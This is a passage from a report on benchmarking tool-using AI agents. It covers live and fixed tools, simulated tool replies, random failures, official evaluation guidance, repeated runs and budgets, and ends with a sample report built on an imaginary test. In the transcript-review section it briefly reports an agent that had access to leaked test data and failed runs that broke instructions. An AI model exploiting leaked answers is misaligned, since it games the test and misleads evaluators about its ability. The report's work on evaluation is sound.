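The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is stricter and requires a set-up that doesn't change over time, which rules out live websites. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but a test that follows this rule can't measure how often real services fail. Fixed tools are therefore better for ranking agents, while live tools are better for estimating how well one agent will serve its users.

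Tools that replay recorded replies can return nothing simply because a reply was never recorded. If the harness stored replies for "Tarnbrook Joinery" but not for "Tarnbrooke Joinery", an agent that correctly changes the first spelling to the second would get an empty reply. The harness should report a missing recording as a fault in the test rather than as a not-found result.

StableToolBench returns a stored reply from a real web service if it has one, and otherwise has a language model simulate the reply. This keeps a test usable after the original services disappear. But a simulated registry could invent a date of dissolution, and an agent that repeated it would be wrong even though its answer matched its lookup. Giving the simulator a fixed list of facts would reduce this risk.

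Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, runs in a simulated environment and makes tools fail at random in some of its tasks. Random failures are repeatable on average, but they don't affect all agents equally. If each call fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, a run of *n* calls has at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each call has a 5% chance of failing at random, an agent that makes 5 calls has at least one failure in 23% of runs, and an agent that makes 30 calls has at least one in 79%. More thorough agents therefore meet more failures, so a benchmark with random failures should report both the failure rate per call and the share of runs affected. It could also choose in advance where failures occur, for example on the first registry call in the same 50 tasks for every agent.

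### What official bodies and evaluators recommend

Official guidance is still voluntary and partly in draft. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, introduced a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, for both language models and agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from nine countries and the European Union. The network formally excludes tests of agents from this guidance but says many of the practices apply to them.

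The Agentic Benchmark Checklist gives the most specific advice on tools. Testers should plan for outages, state the version of every tool, and keep required tools accessible throughout the test. In a separate post on cheating, NIST suggests standardising what agents may use in each benchmark. This would help with a problem in LiveAgentBench, where each commercial agent came with its own tools.

The international network gives the fullest advice on records. It recommends keeping complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the environment, and the grader's decisions. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different limits on how much text it can read. Finally, the network recommends recording which settings the evaluators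 tried and discarded, and choosing settings on different questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise, an evaluator could try several call limits and publish only the highest score.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets out disclosure principles for all kinds of evaluators so that readers can interpret and compare results.

Several groups recommend reviewing transcripts. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, describes joint work with the UK institute on building transcript scanners and checking that they work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, shows why such reviews are useful. Its researchers analysed 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and found that one agent for τ-bench had access to leaked test data and that many failed runs involved a violated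 instruction.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from Princeton to the NIST draft, draws on a study that some of the same researchers worked on. According to the comment, the draft recommends documenting the test settings and considering whether to publish results for each question as well as totals. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

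The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in a study of 14 models. An agent with a 70% success rate may fail the same 30% of tasks every time, or different tasks in each run. An operator can keep the agent away from the tasks it fails only if they are the same each time. The researchers also recommend injecting errors and timeouts and reporting how much performance changes.

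In their own tests, agents often handled timeouts and malformed replies well, but in ToolMaze a single temporary error sharply lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate. The tests differ in tasks, prompts and faults, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A claim that an agent "handles tool failures" means little unless the report states which failures occurred and what the agent had to do about them.

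AISI recommends publishing a curve of scores at several token budgets, since scores often rise with the budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking where extra tokens stop making harder tasks solvable. An evaluator who can test only one budget would learn the most from that one.

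### A sample report

Below is a report for an imaginary test of one agent on 200 questions about companies, including one asking when Tarnbrook Joinery dissolved. "Published" marks items that an official body, evaluator or research group recommends reporting or checking. "Inferred" marks items justified by the experiments and examples described so far.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | Model M, version of 14 September 2026, served by its developer; harness 3.2 | Published |
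| Tools and versions | Web search 2.4, page reader 1.8, company registry 5.0 | Published |
| Live or fixed | Search and page reader live, 5–9 October 2026; registry a fixed copy from 1 October | Published |
| Token limit | 500,000 per run, counting everything the model reads and writes | Published |
| Call limit | 10 in total; failed calls count | Inferred |
| What the agent was told | Both limits in the prompt; calls remaining after each result | Inferred |
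| At the call limit | The harness rejects further calls and asks once for a final answer | Inferred |
| Retry rules | No automatic retries; the agent may repeat any call | Inferred |
| Failed calls | 248 of 6,200 (4.0%), all from the live tools; another 62 (1.0%) malformed | Inferred |
| Not-found results | 744 of 6,200 calls (12.0%) | Inferred |
| Runs that reached a limit | 110 of 1,000 reached the call limit, and 56 of these gave no answer; none reached the token limit | Inferred |
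| Blocked tasks | 40 of 200, fixed before the test; two people confirmed that no tool had the answer; scored separately | Inferred |
| Repeated runs | 5 per task; of the 160 solvable tasks, 72 succeeded every time, 64 sometimes and 24 never | Published |
| Transcript audit | Scanner flagged 120 runs; people confirmed tool faults in 14, of which 5 made the agent fail | Published |
| Check on the grader | Agreed with people on whether evidence supported the answer in 93 of 100 cases | Published |
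| Cost | 9¢ per run; 17¢ per supported correct answer | Published |

The cost per supported correct answer is the cost of all 1,000 runs divided by the 520 supported correct answers. It adapts the cost per success that Irregular proposes.

The next table shows how the runs ended. Its separate counts of abstentions and unsupported answers are inferred items.

| Ending | Solvable tasks (800 runs) | Blocked tasks (200 runs) |
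|---|---|---|
| Supported correct answer | 520 (65%) | 0 |
| Unsupported answer that matches the key | 32 (4%) | 8 (4%) |
| Wrong answer, supported by a source | 36 (4.5%) | 0 |
| Wrong answer, unsupported | 60 (7.5%) | 36 (18%) |
| Abstention | 112 (14%) | 140 (70%) |
| No answer at the limit | 40 (5%) | 16 (8%) |

The agent gave 692 answers, of which 136 (20%) were unsupported. A single success rate for all 1,000 runs, based on the original answer key, would have been 56%, including 40 lucky or remembered answers.

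Finally, the tester repeats the whole test with two other limits on tool calls and tells the agent the new limit each time. Reporting scores at several token budgets is a published recommendation, but applying it to tool calls is an inference.

| Call limit | Supported correct, solvable tasks | Abstained, blocked tasks | No answer at the limit, all runs | Cost per supported correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
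| 5 | 51% | 66% | 14.0% | 15¢ |
| 10 | 65% | 70% | 5.6% | 17¢ |
| 20 | 67% | 71% | 1.0% | 22¢ |

The 95% range for the 65% result is about 59% to 71%, so the test can't show whether the agent does better with 20 calls than with 10. Five calls are clearly too few for many of these questions. An operator who allows only five should expect the agent to give correct, supported answers to about half of the solvable questions and to end one run in seven without an answer.
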